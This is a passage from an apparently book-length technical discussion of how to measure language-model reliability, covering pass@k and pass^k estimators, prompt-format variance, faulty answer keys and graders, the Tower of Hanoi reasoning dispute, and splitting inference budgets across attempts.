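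The five best of 18 models had a pass@1 of 96% to 98%. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest model scored 18.6%.

Faisal also writes that even the best model fails nearly 8% of the time, which misreads the measure. That model, Astra, answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try, so it failed 2.2% of the time. The figure of nearly 8% is the share of prompts for which it did not get all 16 answers right.

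Astra's pass rate was 97.8%. If attempts were independent, a model with that pass rate on every prompt would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. Astra's score was almost exactly 92.3%, which would require a pass rate of 99.5% on every prompt if attempts were independent. Astra did much better than 70% because its errors were concentrated in a few families. Once a family has one wrong answer, further wrong answers in that family lower the score only slightly more.

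The published scores show roughly how concentrated the errors were. Astra answered each of the 544 prompts six times and got about 72 of the 3,264 answers wrong. Its family score corresponds to 125.7 of the 136 families. Since this isn't a whole number, some families probably received partial credit, as they would under the formula for pass^k. Under that formula, a family loses two thirds of its credit for a single wrong answer. The total loss was about 10.3 families, so at most 15 families could contain errors. All of the wrong answers would then fall within at most 60 of the 544 prompts.

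Astra's results are therefore closer to test B than to test A. Twelve prompts that always failed, each in a different family, would give a pass@1 of 97.8% and a family pass^4 of 91.2%, very close to Astra's scores. The totals don't show whether each affected family had one variant that nearly always failed or several that failed now and then. In the first case, asking the same question again would seldom help.

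Across the models, 73% of wrong answers came from mistakes in visual perception. According to Faisal, misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of the total, and miscounted objects made up 23%. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning before answering helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

All five leading models scored 100% on family pass@4, the lenient counterpart of the strict measure. Faisal describes this as solving a family at least once. If one correct answer anywhere in a family is enough, a score of 100% is weak evidence of reliability, because a model with a 50% chance of passing on every prompt would get at least one of 16 attempts right 99.998% of the time. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two measures the Family Reliability Gap, and it ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Since nearly every model scores close to 100% on the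 lenient measure, the gap is roughly 100 minus the strict score.

The selection of prompts makes the scores lower than they would be on easy questions in general. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues gave candidate seeds to five models, four times each, and kept a seed only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Even a seed that each model passed 97% of the time would have a 46% chance of meeting this condition. They also required that the task be simple, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a failure would look absurd.

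As with Humanity's Last Exam, the filter puts the models used in it at a disadvantage. Those models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google says frontier models made significant progress on the test over the six months before its release. Some of that progress may come from comparing newer models with those whose mistakes helped to choose the prompts.

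### Lucky guesses and faulty reasoning

A single pass can also overstate what a model knows. On questions with m options, the standard correction for guessing turns a score s into

(s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

Correcting for guessing lowers a score of 60% on four-option questions to 47%. The correction assumes that the model either answers correctly without guessing or guesses evenly among all the options. If it can rule out two options, its guesses succeed half the time and the correction is too small. If most of its guesses go to one plausible wrong option, the correction is too large.

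Requiring several correct answers in a row can also remove the effect of lucky guesses, without a formula. Suppose a model knows 47% of the answers and makes a new guess at the rest on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 60%, but its pass^4 is 47%, because four lucky guesses in a row are rare. If the model repeats its first guess every time, pass^4 stays at 60%. The correction for guessing would still work then, so it is worth using both methods on multiple-choice tests.

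Exact-match questions leave less room for guessing because the model has to produce the answer itself. But a model can still reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied this with 79 exact-match physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution to every question in numbered steps, for a total of 237 solutions.

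| Result | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Right answer, no error in the reasoning | 130 |
| Right answer, at least one genuine error | 24 |
| Wrong answer | 83 |

Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 16% contained a false step. Counting only right answers without such a step would lower the pass rate from 65% to 55%.

Not all of the 24 solutions are lucky answers, because Yeadon and colleagues marked the first false claim in each solution, whether or not the final answer depended on it. They counted an abandoned approach as an error only if it included a false claim. The labels are also uncertain. Physicists' judgments of whether a solution contained an error matched the outcome of a separate debate between two AI models in only 79% of cases, and the lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24.

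Repeating the question may not expose faulty reasoning. A model that has memorised an answer can give it every time with a bad argument, and two errors that cancel once may cancel again. Changing the numbers or the set-up is a better check, because errors that cancel in one version may not cancel in another. The families in Humanity's First Exam do this for simple tasks, and the same approach would work for physics problems.

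### Ambiguous questions and mistaken graders

A common objection to all-correct scores is that they penalize the model for faults in the test. The table shows how three such faults would affect a perfect model's score on a test structured like Humanity's First Exam, if the faulty prompts were spread randomly across the families.

| Fault in the test | One attempt | Four attempts at one prompt | All 16 in a family |
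|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of prompts have a wrong answer key | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| 2% of prompts are ambiguous, and the model picks the expected reading half the time | 99% | 98% | 93% |
| The grader rejects 2% of correct answers at random | 98% | 92% | 72% |

A wrong answer key does no extra harm when the model repeats the same prompt, since the model fails that prompt anyway. It does more harm when several prompts must all succeed. Random grading errors are much worse, because each additional attempt is another chance for a grading mistake. This risk is greatest when a language model does the grading, as in MM-ToolSandBox, where repeated judgements of the same finished work gave different scores.

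Faults of this size are common in well-known benchmarks. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because in 2025 Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

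When Rabanser and colleagues left out the faulty tasks, accuracy rose significantly for all the agents. Their stated confidence also looked much more accurate, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Outcome consistency didn't reliably improve, as you would expect if the agents failed many of the faulty tasks every time, since constant failure counts as perfect consistency. Princeton University's letter says that errors in a benchmark can distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. The evidence supports this for confidence, but not for outcome consistency.

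For Humanity's First Exam, the objection is plausible for the highest scores. If 2% of the prompts had wrong answer keys, a perfect model would score 98% on single attempts and 92% on families, almost the same as Astra. Astra's scores alone can't establish or rule out that many faults. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly and that the raters averaged 90.8%. Badly broken seeds would have failed that check, but a question that one person in four read differently could have passed it. Astra's single-attempt score was also higher than the raters' average, so people also fall short of the standard the exam sets for models.

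The objection is much weaker for the other models. A wrong answer key or a broken question affects every model, and Astra still earned 92.4% of the available credit, so faults that affect all models alike can explain at most 7.6 points of any model's shortfall. Claude Fable 5.2 fell short by 26.3 points and the weakest model by 81.4. Most of their failures must therefore come from the models themselves, unless they interpret ambiguous questions very differently from Astra.

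Testers can check for the remaining faults by reading the items that the best models fail. They can start with items where the models repeatedly give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, as Zhang and colleagues did with school maths problems. Grading the same answers several times would also show how many of the failures came from the grader.

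## Experiments that change only the wording or the answer format

A plain prompt is one of many ways to ask a question. Another tester might put the options in a different order, type "ANSWER" instead of "Answer" or phrase the instruction differently, without changing the meaning. The score depends partly on which version the tester chose, and repeating that version doesn't show how much.

### Formatting in older models

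In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts. They wrote a grammar that generates formats with different spacing, capitalization, separators and numbering styles. One format might put "Passage:" and "Answer:" on the same line with two vertical bars between them, while another puts them on separate lines. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and compared the best score with the worst.

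The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst prompt formats was 7.5 percentage points. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by 76 points depending on the format. Differences between formats persisted in larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt, and after extra training to follow instructions. When GPT-3.5 was tested with 320 formats, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

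These gaps are between the best and worst formats, so they overstate the difference between two typical formats. If scores were normally distributed across formats, a gap of 7.5 points between the best and worst of ten would mean a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and two formats picked at random would differ by about 2.7 points on average.

The choice of format could change which model came out ahead. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other model led by at least 2 points under another format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same prompt doesn't prevent this.

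The models are now obsolete, and most of the prompts contained one or five worked examples, so these figures don't apply directly to plain prompts today. But the experiment established the method of treating a prompt as one draw from a large set of equivalent prompts, and later researchers have used it on newer models.

### Wording as a source of variance

The formula for the standard error needs another term if the prompt is a random draw. Suppose a change of wording raises or lowers the pass probability of every item by the same amount, and that this shift has variance V across wordings. A tester uses P wordings and makes R attempts at each of N fixed items, divided evenly among the wordings. The variance of the score is then

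V/P + W/(N × R)

where W is the within-item variance, as before. More items or more attempts shrink only the second part. The first part shrinks only if the tester uses more wordings.

W is 0.15 in the worked example from the discussion of standard errors. The table adds a standard deviation of 2.4 points between wordings, a rough figure based on Sclar and colleagues' median.

| Design | Standard error |
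|---|---|
| 100 items, one run | 4.6 points |
| 100 items, five runs with the same wording | 3.0 points |
| 100 items, five runs with five wordings | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 items, one run | 2.7 points |

Five runs, each with a different wording, give a more precise score than one run on a test ten times as long, and they need half as many attempts. If every run used the same wording, the standard error would never fall below 2.4 points, however many runs there were.

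These figures apply when the goal is to estimate the model's average over all reasonable wordings. If a company will always use the same prompt, that prompt is the right one to test, and V doesn't matter.

### How many rewordings are enough

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, propose a way to choose the number of wordings. It has four steps:

1. Choose a margin of error and an acceptable risk of exceeding it. They suggest one percentage point and 10%.
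2. Define the set of equivalent prompts, for example by listing the instructions, separators and option labels that can vary.
3. Run one reference model on a large number of these prompts, such as 100, and treat the average as the true value. Then draw smaller samples of prompts and find the smallest size at which the sample average nearly always stays within the margin.
4. Test every model on that many randomly chosen prompts, and report the spread of the scores as well as their average.

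The study applied the method to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on the benchmarks GPQA Diamond, MMLU and SimpleQA (a test of short factual questions). The number of prompts needed depended on both the model and the benchmark.

The spread was modest for most of the 15 combinations, with a median variance between prompts of 0.0003 (a standard deviation of about 1.7 points). On each benchmark, however, one model had a standard deviation between 5.6 and 7.1 points.

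The procedure in step 3 uses the 95th percentile of the absolute error, so it allows only a 5% risk of missing the margin, although the stated target is 10%. Under the normal approximation, a tester needs about (1.96 × s)² prompts to stay within one point with a 5% risk of missing, where s is the standard deviation between prompts in points.

| Standard deviation between prompts | Prompts needed |
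|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 |
| 1.7 points | 12 |
| 3.2 points | 40 |
| 7.1 points | 194 |

The last row shows that the method can underestimate the number of prompts needed. If it treats 100 prompts as the full set, a sample of all 100 has no error by definition, so its estimate can never exceed 100. For a standard deviation of 7.1 points, it would give an estimate of about 67 prompts, roughly a third of the number required.

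The choice of reference model also matters. Lior and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B needed more prompts than Llama 3.3 70B, so a tester could use the smaller model to find a number of prompts that is enough for the larger one. That result comes from one pair of related models. If the reference model's scores vary little between prompts, a tester would use far too few prompts for a model whose scores vary unusually widely, and each of the three benchmarks had one such model.

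Some of the variation between prompts may be ordinary variation between attempts. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the pass rate of a model with a within-item variance of 0.1 would have a variance of 0.0005 between runs of the same prompt. Ten of the 15 reported variances between prompts are smaller than that. A tester should therefore repeat one prompt unchanged and subtract the variance between those runs from the variance between prompts.

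Lior and colleagues conclude from the overlapping spreads that there is often no definitive winner, since someone could pick a prompt that favours a particular model. Their warning about picking prompts is sound, but comparing two models prompt by prompt may show a clear difference even when their spreads overlap.

### Thirty-two versions of an easy test

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, made such comparisons with 15 open models of up to 7 billion parameters. They presented each of 2,365 four-option science questions from ARC-Easy in 32 configurations, combining four instruction wordings, four orders of the options, and either no worked examples or two. They took the model's most probable option letter as its answer. This involves no random sampling, so the same prompt always gives the same answer and all the variation comes from the configurations.

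The table shows four of the models. The spread is the difference between a model's best and worst configuration.

| Model | Average accuracy | Spread | Reliability of one configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 61.0% | 26 points | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 88.6% | 4 points | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.2% | 1.1 points | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | 52 points | 0.34 |

In the Qwen2.5 family, the spread shrank as the models grew, but size and accuracy don't guarantee a small spread. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 88.5% without examples and only 67.7% with two. The drop came from how the examples appeared in the prompt. With one of the four wordings, the model scored 36.6% when Li and Ni wrote the two examples directly above the question, and 89.5% when they presented the same examples as earlier turns of a conversation.

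Adding two examples to the prompt also changed the ranking. Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.8 points higher than Qwen2-1.5B without examples and 16.6 points lower with two. Averaging over both settings puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Li and Ni therefore keep results for different numbers of examples separate, because a term such as "two-shot accuracy" specifies the number. They do average over wordings and option orders, which a published score rarely specifies.

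Most rankings were more stable. Across four benchmarks, 221 of 270 pairs of models had the same clear winner with and without examples. The clear winner changed in only 16 pairs, 15 of which included Llama-3.2-3B. Li and Ni later wrote four new wordings for ARC-Easy, and only one of the 93 clear winners there changed. A prompt can badly distort a comparison, but most of the distortion in this experiment came from one combination of model and format.

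### What a reliability of 0.65 means

Reliability measures how well one configuration identifies which items are hard for a model. Its formula uses the between-item variance B and the within-item variance W, with configurations in place of attempts. Li and Ni first remove any shift that affects all items equally. The reliability of an average over K configurations is

B / (B + W/K)

Reliability is 1 on the hypothetical test B and 0 on test A, because the differences between test A's items in any one run are pure chance. In the worked example, where B is 0.09 and W is 0.15, reliability would be about 0.38.

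The highest reliability for any model on ARC-Easy was 0.65, and a stable average isn't enough to raise it further. For example, Qwen2.5-7B gets about 90 of the 2,365 questions wrong under a typical configuration. A reliability of 0.65 implies that under another configuration it gets about 60 of those wrong again, answers the other 30 correctly, and makes about 30 new mistakes. The number of mistakes hardly changes, although a third of them are on different questions.

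A strong model always passes most of the easy questions, so nearly all the variation comes from the few it sometimes fails. For many of these, the outcome depends on the wording or on the order of the options. Averaging over several configurations makes the results more reliable. If a single configuration has a reliability of 0.65, averaging over five raises it above 0.9, while a model at 0.34 needs 18 configurations. The average over all 32 configurations had a reliability of at least 0.85 for every model that scored above chance.

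The 0.65 limit covers only small models that chose a letter without reasoning first, and it combines prompts with and without examples, which Li and Ni otherwise keep apart. Reliability also depends on how much the items differ in difficulty. If they were all equally hard for a model, the coefficient would be 0 however little the wording mattered.

### Small changes in the average, large changes on single items

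Changing the wording can have large effects on single items but a small effect on the average, because the item effects tend to cancel. Suppose a new wording shifts the pass probability by 30 points on each of 198 items, and each shift is independent and equally likely to be up or down. The average then typically changes by about 2.1 points (30/√198). The Wharton comparison of polite and commanding prompts showed this pattern.

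A prompt's effects on individual items do not cancel out in the average when it shifts many of them in the same direction. Llama-3.2-3B's loss with worked examples was of this kind, and a longer test would have measured it more precisely but not reduced it. A tester can check whether the effects cancel by running a few different prompts on the whole test and comparing the averages. Even if the averages agree, conclusions about any single question require comparing the results item by item.

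Wording matters when testing whether a model meets a pass threshold. Suppose a model always answers an item correctly with half of all reasonable wordings and never with the rest. A tester who makes 29 attempts with one wording will see either 29 passes or 29 failures. By the usual rule, 29 passes would show that the pass probability is above 90%, but only for that wording. With 29 different wordings, the tester would see about 15 passes and learn that the result depends on the wording.

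Dividing the attempts among several wordings is therefore a better way to find out whether a model can do an item in general. But if users will all see the same fixed prompt, extra wordings would waste attempts. A tester who wants to explain a failure needs both several wordings and repeated attempts at each, because a mixture of passes and failures over 29 wordings could also come from an item that passes half the time under every wording.

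### Prompts for models that reason first

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer might depend less on the prompt, since they can restate the question and plan their own steps. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared three prompts on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The first contained only the question, and the second added an instruction to think step by step. The third, which was the most restrictive, included instructions to act as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and to use no common sense or outside knowledge.

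| Prompt | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 88% | 97% | 94.0% |
| Step by step | 93% | 99% | 96.4% |
| Restrictive rules | 97% | 97% | 94.0% |

Khan concludes that rules that protected GPT-4o from mistakes hurt GPT-5's performance, and calls this the "Prompting Inversion". In one problem, a phone was "two times older" than another phone that was one year old. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5 interpreted this as two years old, as expected. With the restrictive rules, it added twice the age to the original age and got three.

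The GPT-4o half of the claim is based on a difference of four problems. Even if the rules fixed four mistakes and caused none, two equally good prompts would differ at least this much, in either direction, 12.5% of the time. The GPT-5 half has better statistical support. The step-by-step prompt led to 48 errors and the restrictive one to 79, a gap of at least 2.7 standard errors even if the two prompts failed on entirely different problems.

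But the restrictive prompt and the bare question each produced 1,238 correct answers on the full test, so the rules lowered the score only in comparison with the step-by-step prompt. The paper's title also overstates its results, because asking for step-by-step reasoning still raised GPT-5's score by 2.4 points over the question alone.

I would treat the inversion as a hypothesis worth testing, not as an established change in how models respond to prompts. Khan asked each question only once per prompt and tested only one subject. The paper's label for GPT-5 includes a date in October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released that model, so it's unclear which model produced the answers. The paper also counts GPT-4o's answer of 540 metres under the step-by-step prompt as an error, although it gives 540 metres as the correct answer.

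Neither Khan nor Lior and colleagues tested a model from 2026. Humanity's First Exam included such models and varied its questions, but the variants also changed objects and layouts, so its scores don't isolate the effect of wording. A proper test would give current reasoning models several equivalent prompts, repeat each prompt several times, and compare the variation between prompts with the variation between attempts at the same prompt.

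### A dispute over written-out puzzle solutions

A prompt also determines what kind of answer the tester will accept. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asked models to solve four kinds of puzzle by writing out every move, and a program checked each move. The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.

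Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, though they were mostly far below their length limits. The researchers interpreted this as a fundamental limit on the models' ability to reason.

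Chance can't explain the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size, and when all 25 fail, the upper limit on the pass probability is 11%. But every attempt required the same kind of answer, so the failures show only that the model rarely produces a complete and correct list of moves. It might still be able to show in another way that it knows the solution.

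Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the failures came mainly from the experiment's design. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The objections concern the length of the answers, impossible puzzles, a misleading instruction and the choice of answer format. Some of them hold up much better than others.

#### The length of the answer

The objection about length was that the models ran out of space under their output limit of 64,000 tokens. An early version of the reply assumed that a model had to write out the growing list of moves again at every step, which would exhaust the limit with about seven disks. Commenters pointed out that models write the list only once. The corrected version estimates ten tokens per move, so the limit allows 12 disks, and concedes that most models failed before nine. Running out of space therefore doesn't explain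 the collapse.

Lawsen then argued that models stop early because they treat the full list as too long. The evidence is a replication on Twitter in which a model described the pattern and added, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This shows that some failures are abbreviated answers, but not how many. Shojaee and colleagues kept only answers in the requested format. Their analysis of where the first error occurred doesn't show how many either, because an incomplete list could also count as an error at the point where it stops.

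Long answers are also hard to get right simply because one wrong move makes the whole list fail. The model has to succeed at every move, much as pass^k requires every attempt to succeed. The table assumes that each move is correct 99.7% of the time, independently of the others, and uses Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a faultless list |
|---|---|---|---|
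| 5 | 31 | 310 | 91% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 46% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0% |

A constant error rate can therefore turn near-perfect scores into near-total failure with a few more disks, even if the model doesn't lose any ability at a particular size. Lawsen mentions such a calculation but rejects it as a general limit, because a model may detect that a task is too long and adapt.

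The calculation doesn't fit all the results either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error at around move 100 with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12, whereas a constant error rate per move would predict about the same position for both. In another puzzle, River Crossing, it went wrong after about four moves, which is too early for small errors over a long list to explain.

#### Impossible puzzles and an unclear instruction

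Lawsen's strongest objection also concerns River Crossing. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs. Lawsen cites an established result that six or more pairs cannot cross in such a boat. All models were certain to fail those puzzles however many attempts they had, so the results are not evidence about their abilities.

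This objection rules out the larger River Crossing puzzles as evidence but doesn't explain the failures on the smaller ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed even the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 moves. Lawsen also claims that models received zero marks for correctly recognising impossible puzzles, but doesn't say how many answers did so.

The prompt for Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, had a different fault. It asked for a solution in the fewest possible moves, but the checker accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution can be much harder than finding a valid one, so a model that followed the instruction may have done unnecessary work. Lawsen didn't test whether correcting this mismatch would raise the scores.

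#### Asking for a program instead

Lawsen also changed the answer format, asking for a short program that would print the moves instead of the moves themselves. A full solution for 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, or more than 300,000 tokens. The tested models wrote the program with "very high accuracy" and in under 5,000 tokens.

Lawsen says there were too few trials for a firm result, and the reply gives no success rates. It describes the models as the same ones used in the main experiments, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in both. The reply's other models were Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5. The Tower of Hanoi is also a standard programming exercise, so a model could reproduce a program from memory without working out the solution.

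Still, the result is plausible, and it fits one of Shojaee and colleagues' findings. When they put the algorithm in the prompt, performance didn't improve and still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They took this as further evidence of weak reasoning, because following a known method should be easier than discovering one. But if the models already knew the method, supplying it would make no difference. The models lacked the ability, or perhaps the tendency, to carry it out for hundreds of moves without a mistake.

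For the Tower of Hanoi, the two sides are therefore partly measuring different abilities. Someone who needs a model to carry out a long procedure step by step should count the failed lists as failures. If the question is whether the model understands the puzzle, a program should be accepted, ideally for an unfamiliar variant that the model can't have memorised. To compare the two abilities directly, a tester would have to test the same models in both formats on the same solvable puzzles, with at least 25 attempts for each.

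## Experiments that allow more attempts

A programmer can have a model write a hundred versions of a function and keep one that works. The relevant measure is then pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to estimate pass@5 is to let the model try each item five times and count the items with at least one success. This is right on average but noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed making n attempts at each item, where n can be much larger than k. If c of them pass, the estimate for that item is

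1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. For an item with pass probability p, any given set of k attempts contains only failures with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected value of the fraction is also (1 − p)^k, so the estimate is right on average for any n of at least k.

If three of ten attempts pass, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. The naive formula, 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, gives 83% because it treats the five attempts as draws with replacement and can count the same failure several times.

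The naive formula's estimates are too low on average, even though 83% is exactly right if the pass probability is 0.3. The tester doesn't know the pass probability, and ten attempts at such an item will often produce two or four passes instead of three. Over many samples of ten, the naive formula averages 76%, while the estimator of Chen and colleagues averages the correct 83%. The naive formula is biased for the same reason as the shortcut for pass^k, though that shortcut's estimates are too high.

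The table shows the estimator's standard error for pass@5 when every pass probability is 0.3.

| Attempts per item | One item | Average over 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 points | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 21 points | 2.1 points |
| 20 | 13 points | 1.3 points |
| 50 | 8 points | 0.8 points |
| 200 | 4 points | 0.4 points |

Ten or twenty attempts per item give a fairly stable average over a test of this size, but they are too few to judge any one item. Estimating pass@k for a larger k takes more attempts. Chen and colleagues made 200 per problem for values of k up to 100. Even then, if all 200 attempts at a problem fail, the estimate of pass@100 is zero, while the true value could be as high as 78% at 95% confidence.

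According to *PythonSaga* (2024), the developers of the coding model StarCoder made 200 attempts per problem with open models but 20 with models they accessed through an API. Making 20 attempts instead of 200 makes the standard error of pass@1 on a fixed set of problems about three times as large.

### Why the score keeps rising

Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write code, on HumanEval. The model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred.

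The probability of passing varied widely between problems. It was 90%, 17% and 0.5% for three problems that the paper prints as examples. A hundred attempts would almost certainly solve the first two, but would have only a 39% chance of solving the third. If every problem had had a pass probability of 28.8%, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them.

This spread also explains why pass@k tends to rise smoothly over a whole test. A single item's curve is steep, because its chance of at least one success climbs from about 10% to 95% as the number of attempts grows from 0.1/p to 3/p. Items with different pass probabilities make this climb at different points. In a hypothetical test of 100 items, 20 items have a pass probability of 0.5, 20 have 0.05, and so on down to 20 with 0.00005:

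| Attempts | pass@k |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 88% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds 18 to 20 points, because the model becomes likely to solve another group of items at least once. This regular growth doesn't show how the model solves any one item. It also needn't continue, since the curve flattens once the only unsolved items have a pass probability of zero.

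### Finding a right answer and recognising it

Finding a correct answer is enough for pass@k, but a user also has to recognise it. Chen and colleagues measured the difference with Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on self-contained functions:

| How the answer was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 37.7% |
| 100 attempts, taking the one with the highest average log-probability per token | 44.5% |
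| 100 attempts, taking one that passes the benchmark's tests | 77.5% |

The model found a correct program for 77.5% of the problems, but selecting a program by the model's own token probabilities gave a correct one for only 44.5%. A user with no tests would get the lower figure, but could get close to the higher one by writing good tests beforehand.

A majority vote is another way to choose without knowing the answer, but extra attempts can lower its score. The worked example from the discussion of standard errors has pass probabilities of 0.9 on half the items and 0.3 on the other half. If each item has only two possible answers, the scores change as follows:

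| Attempts | pass@k | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 92% | 58% |
| 11 | 99% | 54% |

Voting makes the model more reliable on the easy half and almost always wrong on the hard half. As on test A, voting would do better on the hard items if the model's wrong answers were spread over many different values.

### How extra attempts can change a ranking

Suppose model X has a pass probability of 0.9 on half the items of a test and zero on the rest, while model Y has 0.3 on every item. With one attempt, X leads by 45% to 30%. Y leads by 51% to 49.5% with two attempts and by 97% to 50% with ten. Y is therefore the better choice for a user who can check many answers, although X is better for a user who asks only once.

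Training or settings that make a model stick to its most common approach could move it from Y's pattern towards X's. Chen and colleagues saw a mild form of this with temperature. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied answers help when only one has to be right.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, study the same tradeoff in diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens in any order instead of from left to right. Such a model often fills in the tokens it is most certain of first, which improves single answers but limits variety. They prove that with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a required certainty of 95%, the model has on average fewer than 2.1 effective choices per token.

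In tests of the model WeDLM-8B on HumanEval, a rule based on the probability of the top token had a pass@1 of 72.5%, while a rule based on the gap between the top two tokens had 58.4%. With repeated attempts, they scored 90.5% and 90.3%, so the 14-point lead almost disappeared. More variety doesn't always reduce quality, however. A third rule, based on the entropy of the choices, scored 73.2% on single attempts and 95.0% on repeated ones.

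The length allowed for each attempt can also reverse a ranking. *Budget Internalization* (2026) compared small models trained by reinforcement learning, with a fixed limit on answer length, with the same models before this training. One version of Qwen3.5-4B, trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens, beat the original model by 34.8 points when both had 4,000 tokens to answer, but lost by 30.2 points when both had 64,000. All 18 training runs, across three model families, showed such a reversal.

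The trained models had learned to stop early. On AIME problems, the trained Qwen model wrote about 5,000 tokens on average even when it could use 64,000, while the untrained one wrote about 27,000. The experiment shows that comparing models at a single token budget can favour the model whose training matched that budget. It doesn't show whether the trained model would also fall behind on pass@k, because it varied the maximum length of an answer, not the number of attempts.

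### One long attempt or several short ones

A tester with a fixed number of tokens can use them all on one long attempt or divide them among several. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches on six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

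The total budget ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per task, depending on the benchmark. The table shows average results over the six models when one attempt used the whole budget and when ten attempts shared it equally.

| Benchmark | One attempt | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
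| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Splitting the budget helped most on the two question-and-answer tests, where a short attempt can reach an answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts beat one once the total budget exceeded about 219,000 tokens. On the other three tests, which need many steps with tools, ten attempts beat one only when the total budget was near its maximum.

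The gain on HealthBench is large partly because McFadyen and colleagues counted any score above 0.38, the median, as a pass, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model's answers score close to 0.38, at least one of ten will probably pass without being much better than the rest.

The average gain from splitting the budget fell with model release date on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, but these three results are weak evidence because the sample had only 12 FrontierMath tasks.

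In this study, the model could submit up to 999 answers within a single attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points without that feedback.

Without this feedback, a model that submits several answers still has to choose one as final. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success rates didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct solution kept it.

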